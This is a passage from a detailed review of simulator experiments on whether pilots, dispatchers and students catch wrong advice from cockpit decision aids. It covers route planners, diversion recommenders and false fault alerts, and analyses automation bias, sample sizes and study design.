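A second operator also overrides 20 recommendations, but these are 4 of the 20 wrong ones and 16 of the 80 right ones. The operator overrides 20 percent of each group, so the curves coincide and *d′* is zero. Rejecting one in five recommendations at random would, on average, give the same result.

| Operator | Wrong advice overridden | Right advice overridden | Total overrides | *d′* |
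|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 of 20 (40%) | 12 of 80 (15%) | 20 | 0.78 |
| Second | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 20 | 0 |
| Third | 13 of 20 (65%) | 28 of 80 (35%) | 41 | 0.77 |

The third operator catches many more wrong recommendations than the first, almost entirely because of a lower threshold for rejecting recommendations. The third operator is hardly any better at telling wrong recommendations from right ones. A training course that turned the first operator into the third would therefore have made the operator more suspicious, with almost no improvement in telling good advice from bad. This might still be worthwhile if following bad advice is much more dangerous than rejecting good advice.

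Few pilots will sit through 100 simulated emergencies, so researchers usually have to pool results from people with different thresholds. The formula also can't be used directly if an operator catches every seeded error, because no finite distance on a bell curve corresponds to 100 percent. Researchers then adjust the counts slightly, which can noticeably change the answer in a small study.

### How a simulator differs from a flight

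Wrong advice is usually far more common in experiments than we would expect in service. If a planner were wrong once in 1,000 emergencies and the first operator kept the same two rates, the operator would reject about 150 good recommendations and have a 40 percent chance of catching the bad one. But these rates would probably change. A pilot who has seen a planner make several mistakes in an afternoon has reason to keep checking, while one who has seen it perform well for years may stop. Experiments with frequent errors may therefore overstate the share of errors that crews would catch in service.

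One remedy is to give crews a long series of correct recommendations before a single wrong one. Each crew then provides only one test of whether it catches errors, so the study needs more crews. Zhang and colleagues did this to a limited extent by starting with a scenario in which the planner did well, to establish some trust.

Pilots in a simulator also expect something to go wrong. Watts and colleagues tried to reduce this expectation by including one uneventful flight among the nine and varying when the emergency began. Even so, every emergency began between 45 and 105 seconds into a flight. To motivate the pilots, the team told them that their pay depended on their performance, and revealed only afterwards that everyone would be paid the same.

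Instructions can also make pilots more alert. Zhang and colleagues encouraged participants to think beyond what the planner showed and told them it accounted for only the factors in its table. These instructions were fair to the pilots, but they may have prompted some checks the pilots wouldn't have made on a real flight.

Learning is harder to remove. A pilot who discovers a seeded error in one scenario may distrust the planner in the next. Experimenters can vary the order of scenarios across crews, or put the seeded error last so that it can't affect earlier trials. But if the error always comes last, as in the study by Zhang and colleagues, they can't fully separate its effect from those of practice and tiredness.

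Most simulator sessions are too short to reproduce the fatigue of a long flight. Watts and colleagues acknowledged that real emergencies can happen hours into a flight, but assumed that fatigue would not affect their measures. That assumption is doubtful for a study of checking, because a tired pilot may be more willing to accept the first answer on the screen.

Some of the simulations also had limited realism. Watts and colleagues used a mock-up in which the captain was a recorded voice, posters stood in for some of the displays, and the pilots didn't fly the aircraft. Schmitz and Buch used an online whiteboard and a conference call. Of the nine pilots who completed that study's final questionnaire, six felt hampered by having no colleague to discuss the decision with.

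González Cabeza and colleagues tested two-person crews in a full-motion simulator, which is much closer to airline flying, but they didn't seed any errors in the advice. To judge whether crews catch bad advice, I would give more weight to a study in a plain mock-up with seeded errors and an unaided group than to one in a full-motion simulator without them.

### Who decides which airport is best?

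All of these rates depend on what counts as the right answer, and experienced pilots often disagree about that. In *Wings of Wisdom*, Djartov, Papenfuß and Wies analysed a survey in which 46 participants ranked three airports in each of up to twelve scenarios. Many scenarios had a clear favourite, but in two the margin between the first and second airports was narrow. The survey's designer made the scenarios difficult on purpose, so pilots may agree more often in ordinary diversions.

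Djartov and colleagues scored each airport by giving it one point for every first place, half a point for every second place and a third of a point for every third place. The choice of weights can change the winner. Suppose 20 of 40 pilots rank airport A first and the other 20 rank it third, while 18 rank airport B first and 22 rank it second. A has more first places, but B wins by 29 points to about 26.7. An experimenter using this score would count a recommendation of A as wrong, although half the pilots ranked it first.

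Quintero Guzman, Suchan and Djartov (2026), in *Explainable AI for Emergency Landing Decisions*, used the same survey to train software. They recombined the airports into 7,140 scenarios and labelled a "correct" airport in each according to its similarity to the original twelve. Their best model matched 86 percent of the labels. This figure measures agreement with a formula based on pilots' preferences, and pilots never judged the new scenarios.

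Watts and colleagues used one expert's ranking of the sites. The expert had more than 20,000 flight hours and unlimited time to study each scenario. The planner showed pilots this ranking, but they chose the top site in only 57.8 percent of runs. When there was a fire on board, only one of the eight pilots chose it.

This may be underreliance on good advice, or the pilots may have had good reasons to disagree with the expert. One pilot said that in a fire only the nearest runway matters. The researchers believed that most pilots would agree with the expert if they had enough time, but confirming this would have required a second panel of pilots.

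A panel's preferences can also be a misleading guide to what pilots will do in the simulator. When Zhang and colleagues presented a scenario in which a passenger had a heart attack over the Atlantic, the four pilots in their focus group favoured Faro or a return to Tenerife, but 31 of 32 pilots in the simulator chose Casablanca, which was about ten minutes closer than Faro.

Experimenters can avoid most of these disputes by seeding only errors that nearly all experts recognise, such as a runway too short to stop on. They can still include close decisions if they don't score them as right or wrong. But obvious errors are probably easier to catch than subtle ones, so the measured catch rate may be too high.

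### How much can twelve crews show?

If 12 crews each face one seeded error and all of them catch it, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 22 percent, using the usual 95 percent one-sided bound. With a failure rate of *p*, the chance that 12 independent crews all succeed is (1 − *p*)^12, which equals 0.05 when *p* is about 0.22.

The experimenters would need 59 crews with no failures to bring the bound below 5 percent, and 299 to bring it below 1 percent.

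Comparisons between groups have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues had eight pilots in each group. If two unaided pilots and six aided pilots chose the wrong airport, the difference would not be statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level, even on a one-sided test (p = 0.066).

Small samples are common because pilots and simulators are expensive. John Hansman of MIT told Inside Science that 16 pilots was a reasonable number for a high-fidelity study. A regulator would still need far more crews to show that failures are rare.

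Running more scenarios with the same crews adds less evidence than it seems to. If twelve crews each face five seeded errors, the study records 60 decisions, but a crew that never calls the tower may miss all five errors for the same reason. Treating the decisions as if they came from 60 independent crews would make the result look more certain than it is.

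## Do pilots and dispatchers catch a poor plan?

Pilots and dispatchers often fail to catch a poor plan, although the evidence comes from a handful of small experiments. In one, 4 of 10 pilots accepted a computer's suggestion to fly between two severe thunderstorms, a route that only 1 of 10 chose when they had to draw their own. In another, 6 of 8 pilots followed a recommendation to an airport that was filling up with other diverted flights, while only 1 of the 8 who had no advice chose that airport. Most of the pilots who accepted the poor plans had considered alternatives first.

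### The route between the thunderstorms

In the thunderstorm experiment by Layton and colleagues, the program treated the weather forecast as certain. The researchers recruited 30 pilots from eight major airlines, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, and randomly assigned ten to each of three versions of the program.

In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route on a map by clicking on waypoints, and the computer worked out the fuel, the arrival time and the best altitudes. In the constraints version, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask for the shortest route within them. The automatic version had both tools and also displayed, as soon as the case began, a suggested route chosen to avoid all forecast turbulence and precipitation. All three versions used the same weather data.

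After about an hour and a half of training, each pilot worked through the same four flights in the same order. The poor suggestion came in the third, when the aircraft was two minutes out of Cheyenne on its way to San Antonio. Thunderstorms were scattered over a large area ahead, some reaching 43,000 feet, well above the aircraft's maximum altitude of 33,000. The automatic version suggested an eastern route through the forecast gap between two severe storms. The constraints tool gave the same route if a pilot asked for no turbulence and no precipitation, but allowing light turbulence and light precipitation produced a western route that the researchers considered clearly better.

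The second flight, from Oakland to Joliet, is a useful comparison because the computer made a good suggestion. Pilots could fly north of a line of storms, with a tailwind, or south of it, with a headwind. The southern routes took about eight minutes longer and used about 3 percent more fuel.

| Version | Took the poor eastern route to San Antonio | Took the slower southern route to Joliet |
|---|---|---|
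| Sketching | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Constraints | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Automatic | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

In a NASA report on the experiment, Smith and colleagues write that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. The ratio is right for this sample, but the sample is small, with 4 of 10 pilots accepting the plan in one group and 1 of 10 in the other. Even on a one-sided Fisher's exact test, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 15 percent of the time. Layton and colleagues report no significance test for this comparison.

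They also write that a design could "induce" 40 percent of pilots to select a poor plan. This is too strong, because one of the ten sketching pilots chose the same route without any suggestion. The best estimate of the suggestion's effect is the difference of 30 percentage points between the two groups, and the true figure could be much smaller or larger. The choices alone are therefore weak evidence. The experiment is more valuable for its record of how the pilots made them, since the researchers asked them to think aloud.

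### How an early suggestion changed the pilots' assessment

On the San Antonio flight, nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version worked out routes in more than one general direction, compared with five of the ten with the sketching version and three of the ten with the constraints version. This suggests that pilots with the automatic version didn't trust the computer blindly, since blind trust should have led them to explore the fewest alternatives.

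Several participants then made the same mistake. One pilot compared the suggested eastern route with the original before looking at any weather. He then sketched a western route and checked it for turbulence. The display showed a forecast of moderate turbulence up to 29,000 feet over the last third of the flight, so he rejected the western route and took the eastern one. In the debriefing he said he would prefer the western route.

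This pilot judged his own idea more strictly than the computer's. He rejected the western route because of some turbulence, which is uncomfortable. The computer's eastern route had a more serious weakness, since the two storms might grow and close the gap between them, but nothing on the screen prompted him to consider that. The screen showed the computer's route passing through a gap in the forecast storms, with no turbulence along it. After he ruled out the western route, only the computer's suggestion remained.

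Psychologists call this strategy "elimination by aspects", which means discarding an option because it fails on one criterion instead of weighing all its merits against those of the others. It saves effort, and people use it with or without computers. A computer's suggestion makes the strategy riskier, because the pilot can reject the alternatives and accept the suggested plan without examining it as closely.

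On the first flight, from Portland to the Chicago area, all 30 pilots went north of a line of storms, but their distance from it varied with the version they used. In each of the two versions that could propose a route, nine of the ten pilots took the computer's path, which passed fairly close to the storms. Only two of the sketching pilots chose it, and six stayed farther north. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.004).

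Layton and colleagues traced the difference between the groups to one waypoint in South Dakota. Pilots who sketched a route had to decide there whether to continue east or turn towards the destination. They zoomed in to decide, and the enlarged map showed how close the turn would bring them to the forecast storm. They said things like "If the system moved further north", and chose the wider path. Eighteen of the other 20 pilots looked at the computer's finished route on the map of the whole country, saw that it cleared the storm and did not examine it more closely.

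The computer's path on this flight was reasonable, so nobody made an error by taking it. But the flight shows how a complete plan can remove the occasion for a check. The pilots who sketched their routes began to doubt the forecast while choosing the next leg, though they hadn't set out to question it. A pilot who receives all the legs at once doesn't have to make that choice.

The researchers had made a similar oversight. They had predicted in general terms that suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but hadn't noticed that this applied to the Portland flight. They admitted they had "unintentionally mimicked" the pilots who used the automatic version.

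For these reasons they considered "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. The word accurately describes the outcome, because four pilots followed a suggestion they should have rejected. But a designer can't learn from it that the trouble began with a map at the wrong scale, or with a turbulence display that showed the faults of one route and not the other.

Dispatchers seem open to the same influence. In 1997, Smith and colleagues reported a study of 27 dispatchers and 30 pilots who used three designs of a flight-planning tool. When the tool showed a recommendation early, while people were still working on the problem themselves, it affected how they assessed the situation and judged other solutions. If the tool was brittle and its recommendation poor, the recommendation could strongly push them towards a poor decision. Airlines often rely on the dispatcher and the crew to check each other's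 plans. If both start from the same recommendation, the second check may be much less useful than it appears.

### Poor plans without a computer's help

The pilot who chose the eastern route without a suggestion chose it one leg at a time. He went from Pueblo to Amarillo instead of Tucumcari because Amarillo was farther from a storm, and then to Wichita Falls. Each leg made sense on its own, but together they took him between the two severe storms. While planning the first part of the flight, he was also looking at the forecast for an hour ahead when he needed the current weather. Like the pilot with the automatic version, he said afterwards that the western route was clearly better.

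Another sketching pilot flew east around the entire storm system and used 24 percent more fuel than the western route required. On the Joliet flight, three sketching pilots never opened the wind display, so they didn't know that their southern routes had strong headwinds.

In this experiment, pilots who had to do more of the planning accepted the dangerous route less often but made more choices that wasted time and fuel. Which version is better depends on how often the computer's suggestions are poor and how much worse it is to follow a poor suggestion than to fly an inefficient route. If the computer's suggestion is wrong on one flight in a thousand, the savings on the other 999 are substantial, but a few minutes and 3 percent of the fuel per flight are a small gain compared with the harm of flying into a thunderstorm.

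On the fourth flight, from Albuquerque to New Orleans, one pilot with the constraints version turned down the computer's suggestion after careful thought. He asked for a route around a storm near Dallas, and the computer proposed going north. He sketched a southern route for comparison, relaxed his limits and asked again, and the computer again proposed north. Because the storm was drifting north, he chose the southern route, which took about three minutes longer. The researchers regarded both routes as acceptable, so his choice doesn't count as catching an error, but he had considered the kind of uncertainty that other pilots overlooked on the way to San Antonio.

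None of these flights was an emergency, and the program suggested one route at a time instead of a ranked list. The Hanover experiment is closer to how an emergency planner is used.

### The airport that was filling up

The 32 pilots in the study by Zhang and colleagues came from four German airlines. All but two were first officers, and their median experience was 2,500 flight hours. Each group of eight used a different version of the diversion planner:

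- **No AI:** a map and a table of airports with their runways, weather, flying time and remaining fuel.
- **Recommendations:** the same table, sorted by the planner's score, with up to three airports marked as recommended once an emergency began. Yellow and red marks showed criteria that an airport barely met or failed.
- **Continuous support:** yellow and red hints about possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway. They appeared during normal flight, before anything had gone wrong, and adjusted to the emergency when one occurred. This version never recommended an airport.
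- **Both:** continuous hints in normal flight, then recommendations in an emergency.

The researchers expected pilots who received a recommendation to start from the proposed answer and look for facts that might support it. They intended continuous support to let pilots start from the facts and work out their own answer.

Every pilot flew three scenarios in the same order. The first was an engine failure after departure from Geneva, in which the planner recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle, a sound choice. Thirty of the 32 pilots went there, including all 16 who saw the recommendation. The second was a passenger's heart attack over the Atlantic, and the third contained the seeded error.

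The third flight, from Sharm El Sheikh to Hamburg, was about an hour from landing when a power failure closed Hamburg airport. The planner recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, without accounting for the other diverted flights. One pilot had told the researchers about a real closure in which Hanover ran out of space. To make the recommendation more tempting, the researchers gave Berlin, Dresden and Leipzig slightly unfavourable weather. Pilots who asked what the airline would prefer were told Hanover, Berlin or Düsseldorf.

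The test for noticing the error was lenient. A pilot only had to bring up traffic, for example by saying he would ask air traffic control about it. The researchers then told him that Hanover was running out of capacity. They counted a pilot as overreliant if he chose Hanover without considering traffic.

| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Avoided Hanover because of traffic | Relative risk of choosing Hanover (95% interval) | One-sided p |
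|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 | – | – |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 6 (0.92 to 39.18) | 0.02 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 4 (0.56 to 28.40) | 0.14 |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 3 (0.39 to 23.07) | 0.28 |

The relative risk is the share of pilots who made the error with a given version of the AI divided by the share who made it with no AI. With recommendations alone, 75 percent of pilots made the error, compared with 12.5 percent with no AI, a relative risk of 6.

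As on the San Antonio flight, the pilots who were given recommendations still thought for themselves. All eight considered airports they had come up with on their own, for instance by looking for familiar ones or asking what the company wanted, and five also considered the recommended ones. Two pilots in the group thought of the traffic, and both were among the three who had ignored the recommendations. With so few pilots, we can't tell whether ignoring the list helped them think more widely or whether pilots who think more widely were more likely to ignore it.

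One pilot who had both recommendations and hints described being swayed by a ready answer: "ah okay, if it says so, then we'll take Hanover." Pilots could edit the planner's criteria to see how the ranking changed, and a few did. This was a good way to explore a disagreement about crosswind or fuel, but it couldn't reveal the problem at Hanover because the planner had no criterion for traffic.

### How much the Hanover result can bear

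The intervals in the table are very wide. For recommendations, the data are compatible with anything from a slightly lower risk to one 39 times as high. That range includes no effect, even though Fisher's test gives p = 0.02. The results differ because the interval uses an approximation that works poorly with eight people in a group, while Fisher's test counts the possible outcomes exactly.

The tests were one-sided, so they could detect only an increase in errors. That was defensible, since the researchers had expected an increase, and a two-sided test still gives a p-value of about 0.04. But the researchers also compared three versions with the same eight unaided pilots, and each comparison adds another chance of a false positive. A strict correction would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, and the result would narrowly miss it.

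Of the seven unaided pilots who avoided Hanover, only five gave traffic as a reason. The other two preferred Berlin for other reasons, such as its being closer. If we count only the pilots who mentioned traffic, the gap between no AI and recommendations shrinks from 7 against 2 to 5 against 2, which chance would produce fairly often (one-sided p of about 0.16). Some pilots may also have thought of the traffic without mentioning it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that recommendations changed where pilots went than that they stopped pilots from noticing the traffic.

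It is also hard to say which feature of the planner changed the pilots' choices. Berlin's runway was slightly wet, with braking rated "medium to good", and every version with AI marked the rating in red. Unaided pilots saw the same rating without the colour and either dismissed it in a few words or didn't mention it. Many pilots who saw the red mark found it hard to ignore, even though they considered the braking good enough. One of them said the red mark was why he had looked at Hanover. He was in the continuous support group, which received no recommendations, and half of that group chose Hanover.

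A planner can therefore steer people without recommending anything. A red mark on one airport is a reason to prefer another, and if the threshold for red is badly chosen, the mark is poor advice. The version with recommendations also had the marks, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the ranking from that of the colours. A fifth group with a ranking and no colours would have helped separate the two.

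Zhang and colleagues conclude that adding continuous support to a planner's recommendations reduces overreliance. There were 3 errors out of 8 with the combined version and 6 out of 8 with recommendations alone, but a difference that size between two groups of eight could easily be chance (one-sided p again about 0.16). I would treat it as a promising idea that needs a larger test.

### Time pressure and decision times

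The Hamburg closure was the least urgent of the three scenarios. The pilots had about an hour of flight left and a choice of several suitable airports, and they said in interviews that they had felt no time pressure. Decision time didn't differ significantly between the versions (p = 0.66). Haste therefore can't explain the errors at Hanover, and giving operators more time may not be enough for them to catch a wrong recommendation. The result doesn't show what the same pilots would have done with two minutes to decide.

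In the medical emergency, which was urgent, the planner's advice had no visible effect on pilots' choices. Almost every pilot chose Casablanca, as the planner recommended, including seven of the eight who had no AI, so the recommendation couldn't have raised the number much. Fourteen pilots said they would generally prefer Faro, but Casablanca was closer and the passenger might be dying. Because Casablanca was a reasonable choice, the scenario didn't test whether urgency makes pilots more likely to follow bad advice. Recommending a distant airport would have tested that.

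The planner saved pilots the most time after the engine failure. Compared with pilots who had no AI, those with recommendations decided 85 seconds sooner on average, those with continuous support 99 seconds sooner, and those with both 119 seconds sooner. The 99- and 119-second differences were significant at the usual 0.05 level. The 85-second difference (p = 0.066) met only the looser 0.1 threshold that the researchers also accepted.

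In the medical emergency, pilots with both features decided 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone (p = 0.073). Many of the pilots with both features had already chosen Casablanca during normal flight in case of an emergency, so the recommendation only had to confirm their choice. Pilots who saw the recommendation without having planned ahead had to check it first, and they were no faster than pilots with a plain table. One of the unaided pilots had predicted this, saying that people would want to question the computer, decide for themselves and use everything at once, "and then you'll probably need ages to figure it all out."

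These time savings came in the scenarios where the advice was sound, so they are not evidence that the pilots would have noticed bad advice.

### A planner with the wrong aircraft model

Besides choosing an airport, the crew must work out how to get the aircraft down to the runway. *Techniques For Improving Pilot Recovery From System Failures* (Pritchett, 2001) describes the Emergency Flight Planner, a prototype that Pritchett developed with T. L. Chen for this task. It took a list of actions, such as turns, descents and flap settings, and predicted the resulting path. In one version the pilot had to enter the whole plan, while the other began with a complete plan that the pilot could accept, change or delete.

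Twelve airline pilots each flew six emergencies, 72 runs in all, with one of these versions or with paper charts alone. They had 15 minutes to plan and then took the controls. In six runs the pilot failed to settle onto the radio beams that guide an aircraft to the runway, and in five of those six the pilot wasn't using the planner as the main reference. The planner may have helped, but pilots chose whether to follow it, so those who did may have differed from those who didn't.

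The version without a suggested plan did worst. Pilots who used it reported a higher workload and took longer to land, partly because the plans they made were about a minute and a half longer than the ready-made ones. The journal article on the study, *Development and evaluation of a cockpit decision-aid for emergency trajectory generation* (2001), concludes that a practical aid must be able to suggest safe paths and not merely verify the pilot's own. This is a real counterweight to the thunderstorm experiment. Withholding suggestions may protect pilots from bad ones, but it can also leave them with more work and a later landing. (The pilots also found the keypad cumbersome, which may explain some of the difference.)

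The 72 runs contained no deliberate errors, but the researchers put one in a separate seventh flight. Damage to an aileron, one of the surfaces that roll the aircraft, had reduced its ability to turn left. The planner's model had the direction reversed, so it predicted paths that the aircraft couldn't fly, and the version with ready-made plans suggested one of them.

Eight of the twelve pilots had a version of the planner on this flight, and four appeared to follow its path. Three of those four flew through the beam that marks the runway's centreline and had to turn back, as did two of the eight pilots who weren't using the planner. Overshooting added about three minutes and 12 nautical miles when pilots had used the planner, compared with flights that didn't use it.

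Pritchett describes over-reliance on the erroneous path as common. Four of the eight pilots followed it, which is a high rate but hard to interpret. The other four may not have detected the error, since pilots had also set aside the planner's sound plans on earlier flights. Those who followed the path may have had little chance of detecting the error in time, because an imaginary first officer was flying during the planning stage and the pilots couldn't feel how the aircraft turned until they had made their plan.

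### A misleading fault message

In the other study in Pritchett's report, pilots had a much better chance to catch the error and would crash if they missed it. Twelve US Army helicopter pilots flew a full-motion Black Hawk simulator with an extra display that described system failures and, in the last scenarios, gave instructions. The instructions were about a fault rather than where to land, but pilots faced the same choice between following them and checking them against other information.

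In the final scenario, the helicopter's first engine was losing power and the second was keeping the aircraft in the air. The display wrongly showed a broken drive shaft on the second engine, with an instruction to shut that engine down. The pilot could catch the error only by reading the cockpit instruments carefully. The first engine's speed reads low in both faults, so a quick look at the speed gauge seemed to support the display. The torque gauges, which show how much turning force each engine delivers, contradicted it.

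Five pilots disregarded the display, followed the correct procedure and continued safely. Four shut down the good engine without confirming the fault on the other instruments, and crashed. Two reduced power on the good engine, noticed that the instruments disagreed and recovered. The last pilot also began to follow the display, then stopped and landed without taking either course. He said he "could not resolve the conflict."

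The study had no group without the display, but the pilots' earlier performance is a partial substitute. All twelve had correctly handled a similar fault earlier in the session, with the roles of the engines reversed. They plainly knew the procedure, so the false message is the most likely reason for the seven wrong starts. The pilots also had good reason to trust the display, because in the scenario just before, it had given a correct warning that no other instrument could provide, and following it had prevented an accident.

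Experience didn't protect the pilots, whose total flight time was spread evenly across the outcome groups. Layton and colleagues also found no apparent link between flying experience and performance. With 12 and 30 pilots, neither study could have detected a modest advantage from experience. Still, an airline shouldn't assume that its senior captains will catch poor plans that its first officers miss.

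The two pilots who started to follow the display and then recovered would count as failures if judged only by their first action, and as successes if judged only by the outcome. They survived because reducing an engine's power is reversible. A crew that turns towards the wrong airport can also change its mind, as long as the better airport is still in range.

### Studies without a wrong recommendation

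Two other simulator studies come closer than these to a modern ranked list of airports, but neither seeded an error in it.

The planner tested by Watts and colleagues displayed the expert's own ranking, so its top option was always right by the study's standard. Pilots often chose a different option, so they didn't automatically accept the top one. The study doesn't show whether they could tell a wrong top option from a right one, because they never saw a wrong one.

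Pilots chose one of the expert's top two sites in 84 percent of runs with the dial for filtering out unsuitable sites, and in 65.6 percent without it. The researchers say in their summary that the dial improved the quality of most choices, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.19). The dial didn't make pilots significantly faster either. All eight pilots nevertheless said it made the planner better, and half said much better, so pilots' opinions of a feature are evidently a poor guide to how it affects their decisions.

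After each run, the researchers blanked the screens and asked ten questions about the situation. Pilots answered about half correctly, whether the questions were about simple facts, what those facts meant or what would happen next. Some of the errors came from questions that asked for the codes of invented airports, which nobody had reason to remember. Even so, a pilot can choose the best site from a correct list while knowing little about the situation, and would then have little to go on if the list were wrong.

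The app tested by González Cabeza and colleagues at the DLR ranked airports by distance, fuel on arrival, spare runway length and crosswind. It weighted them equally unless the pilots changed the settings. The seven crews who used it after their flaps jammed valued being able to understand how the ranking worked.

The app hasn't been tested to see whether pilots catch its poor plans. It is a good candidate for such a test because an understandable ranking ought to be easier to check. Pilots can already correct the runway condition that the app uses in its landing calculations, so researchers could give the app an outdated report, like the one in the slushy-runway example, and see whether pilots correct it.

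## What have cockpit experiments found about reliance on alerts and diagnoses?

In cockpit experiments, both pilots and students often follow a false alert or a wrong instruction even when working instruments beside it contradict it. Most aviation research on reliance is about such alerts, monitoring aids and diagnoses, and only part of it applies to a ranked list of runways. A pilot can check a fire warning against other instruments in seconds, because it describes the present. A ranking is a prediction about several possible flights, and no instrument shows that the second runway is better than the first. The error rates in these experiments are therefore a poor guide to how often crews would accept a bad ranking. The reasons people fail to check are more likely to apply, since a pilot who doesn't look at an engine's temperature before shutting it down may also not call the tower to ask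 about slush on the runway.

### A false engine fire

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had about two dozen airline pilots fly a simulated "glass cockpit", in which computer screens replace most of the dials. Some automated functions failed without warning during the flights, and the pilots missed roughly half of these failures.

The best-known event was a false fire message. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that the pilots were flying from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flight, the experimenters had reminded them that five other indicators would also reveal an engine fire. When the message appeared and none of those indicators showed a fire, virtually every pilot shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, however, the same pilots said that the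 message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

Nothing else in the cockpit suggested a fire, so the message must have caused the shutdowns, even though there was no comparison group. It is less certain that the pilots would do the same on a real flight, because shutting down a simulated engine has no real consequences. Ignorance of the right rule can't explain the result, because the pilots could state it when asked.

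Some pilots also "remembered" cues that had never appeared. Mosier and colleagues found that these pilots, when describing their decisions, tended to report signs they would have expected to see in a real emergency. A pilot's sincere account of having checked is therefore weak evidence that the pilot did so. An investigator who asks a crew why it accepted the top runway on a list could also be told about cues that never appeared.

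Aviation Today describes a separate study in which 25 percent of crews using traditional paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75 percent of crews whose electronic equipment automatically sensed the state of the aircraft.

### What an imperfect aid gains and costs

The fire event shows that pilots follow a false message, but to learn whether an aid makes people less watchful, we need to compare them with people who have no aid. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, describes an experiment that compared 80 students, half with a computerised monitoring aid and half without.

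Each student kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. If a gauge moved into its red zone, or the aircraft symbol passed a marker on the map, the student had to press the correct button. There were 100 such events over eight trials. The aid gave a correct instruction on 88 of them, a wrong one on six and none on six. The experimenters told the students who had the aid that it could fail but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

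| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events with a correct instruction | 83.03 correct | 71.85 correct |
| 6 events with no instruction | 2.44 missed (41%) | 0.18 missed (3%) |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction | 3.92 followed (65%) | – |
| All 100 events | 88.67 correct | 83.68 correct |

Only one aided student resisted all six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of the aided students followed all six. The report's discussion gives the aided students' accuracy on the six unprompted events as 65 percent, but they missed an average of 2.44 of the six, which makes their accuracy 59 percent.

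The contrast between 41 and 3 percent may slightly overstate the loss of vigilance. Pressing any button, even the wrong one, counted as noticing an unprompted event, whereas only the correct response counted on the 88 ordinary events, where the unaided students failed about 18 percent of the time. But both groups were scored the same way on the unprompted events, so the lenient scoring can't explain why the aided students did so much worse.

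The aided students still did better overall. They gained about 11 correct responses on the events the aid handled well and lost about six on the 12 where it failed. If those rates stayed the same and every mistake were equally bad, the aid would do more good than harm as long as it failed on fewer than about one event in five. If a mistake made when the aid fails were ten times as harmful as an ordinary one, that limit would drop to about one in 40. An aid can therefore improve the average score and still do more harm than good where its failures lead to the worst accidents.

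The groups with and without the aid rated the task equally difficult. The aided students tracked the target no better, so the attention they saved on the gauges does not seem to have helped them elsewhere.

On average, the students underestimated the aid. Its instructions were right 94 percent of the time, but their average estimate was about 82 percent. Students who thought a larger share of its instructions were wrong made fewer errors of both kinds. Suspicion may have protected them, or, because they answered the questions afterwards, those who had caught the wrong instructions may simply have had more of them to report.

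Commission errors were more closely tied to students' attitudes about responsibility. Those who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" followed its wrong instructions much more often (a correlation of 0.66). A person can consider an aid fairly unreliable and still rely on it to monitor the gauges.

### A second person, accountability and training

Airliners have two pilots partly so that one can catch the other's mistakes. To test whether a second person reduces errors, Skitka's group gave 144 students a shorter version of the same task, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. On average, the students missed 1.85 of the six unprompted events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that pairs were as likely as individuals to make either kind of error.

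The second student was not much like a first officer. While one student flew and pressed all the buttons, the other had to help monitor and work through 75 multiplication problems. A colleague whose only task was to look for contradictions might catch more. The comparison of 48 pairs with 48 individuals could also have missed a modest benefit, such as half an error fewer out of six. A parallel NASA study found that two-pilot crews made these errors too, but it had no solo pilots for comparison.

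One possible explanation is "social loafing", people's tendency to put in less effort when they share a task. For example, people clap and cheer less loudly in a group than alone. Skitka suggested to Aviation Today that people may also loaf when their partner is a computer. If so, each pilot in a crew of two could leave the checking to the other pilot or to the planner.

The experiment with pairs also compared three ways of preparing students to use the aid. The experimenters told one group that they could check the aid's instructions, told a second that they must, and taught a third about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The first group followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. Only the third group did significantly better than the others. Half the students in each group also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction,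 which made no detectable difference.

Teaching people about the bias therefore helped more than ordering them to check, but the students taught about it still followed 43 percent of the wrong instructions. The teaching didn't reduce omission errors. This may be because a warning about bad advice prompts people to check a gauge only when the aid gives advice, and omission errors occur when it gives none.

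The evidence on accountability is mixed. In the glass-cockpit study, making some pilots answerable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of their assigned group, were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. However, Mosier and colleagues found this pattern only when they went back over the data, and conscientious pilots might both feel more accountable and check more. In a later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), students made fewer errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Legal responsibility for a diversion is not clearly comparable to the accountability in these experiments, since every airline captain already carries it.

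### Why people look at the gauges less

The classic demonstration of complacency, or reduced monitoring, is an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993). Participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the engines for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any it missed. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others. The group with constant reliability caught only about a third of the missed malfunctions, while the other group caught about four-fifths. When monitoring the engines was the only task, people caught nearly all the malfunctions the automation missed.

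Laziness or trust alone does not easily explain the last result, because the participants monitored well when they had nothing else to do. The result fits the attentional account in Parasuraman and Manzey's review, in which people attend to manual work at the expense of an automated task that seems to be going well. The review also found complacency in both experts and novices, and practice alone did not remove it.

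On this account, checking a reliable system less often is partly sensible. Suppose a pilot has ten seconds and can check only the planner's weather data or a hydraulic pressure gauge. If the weather data have been right on the last 500 flights and the hydraulic system is leaking, the gauge is the better choice, even though the data might be wrong this time. A pilot who checks the gauge and misses an error in the weather data has been unlucky, but not necessarily careless.

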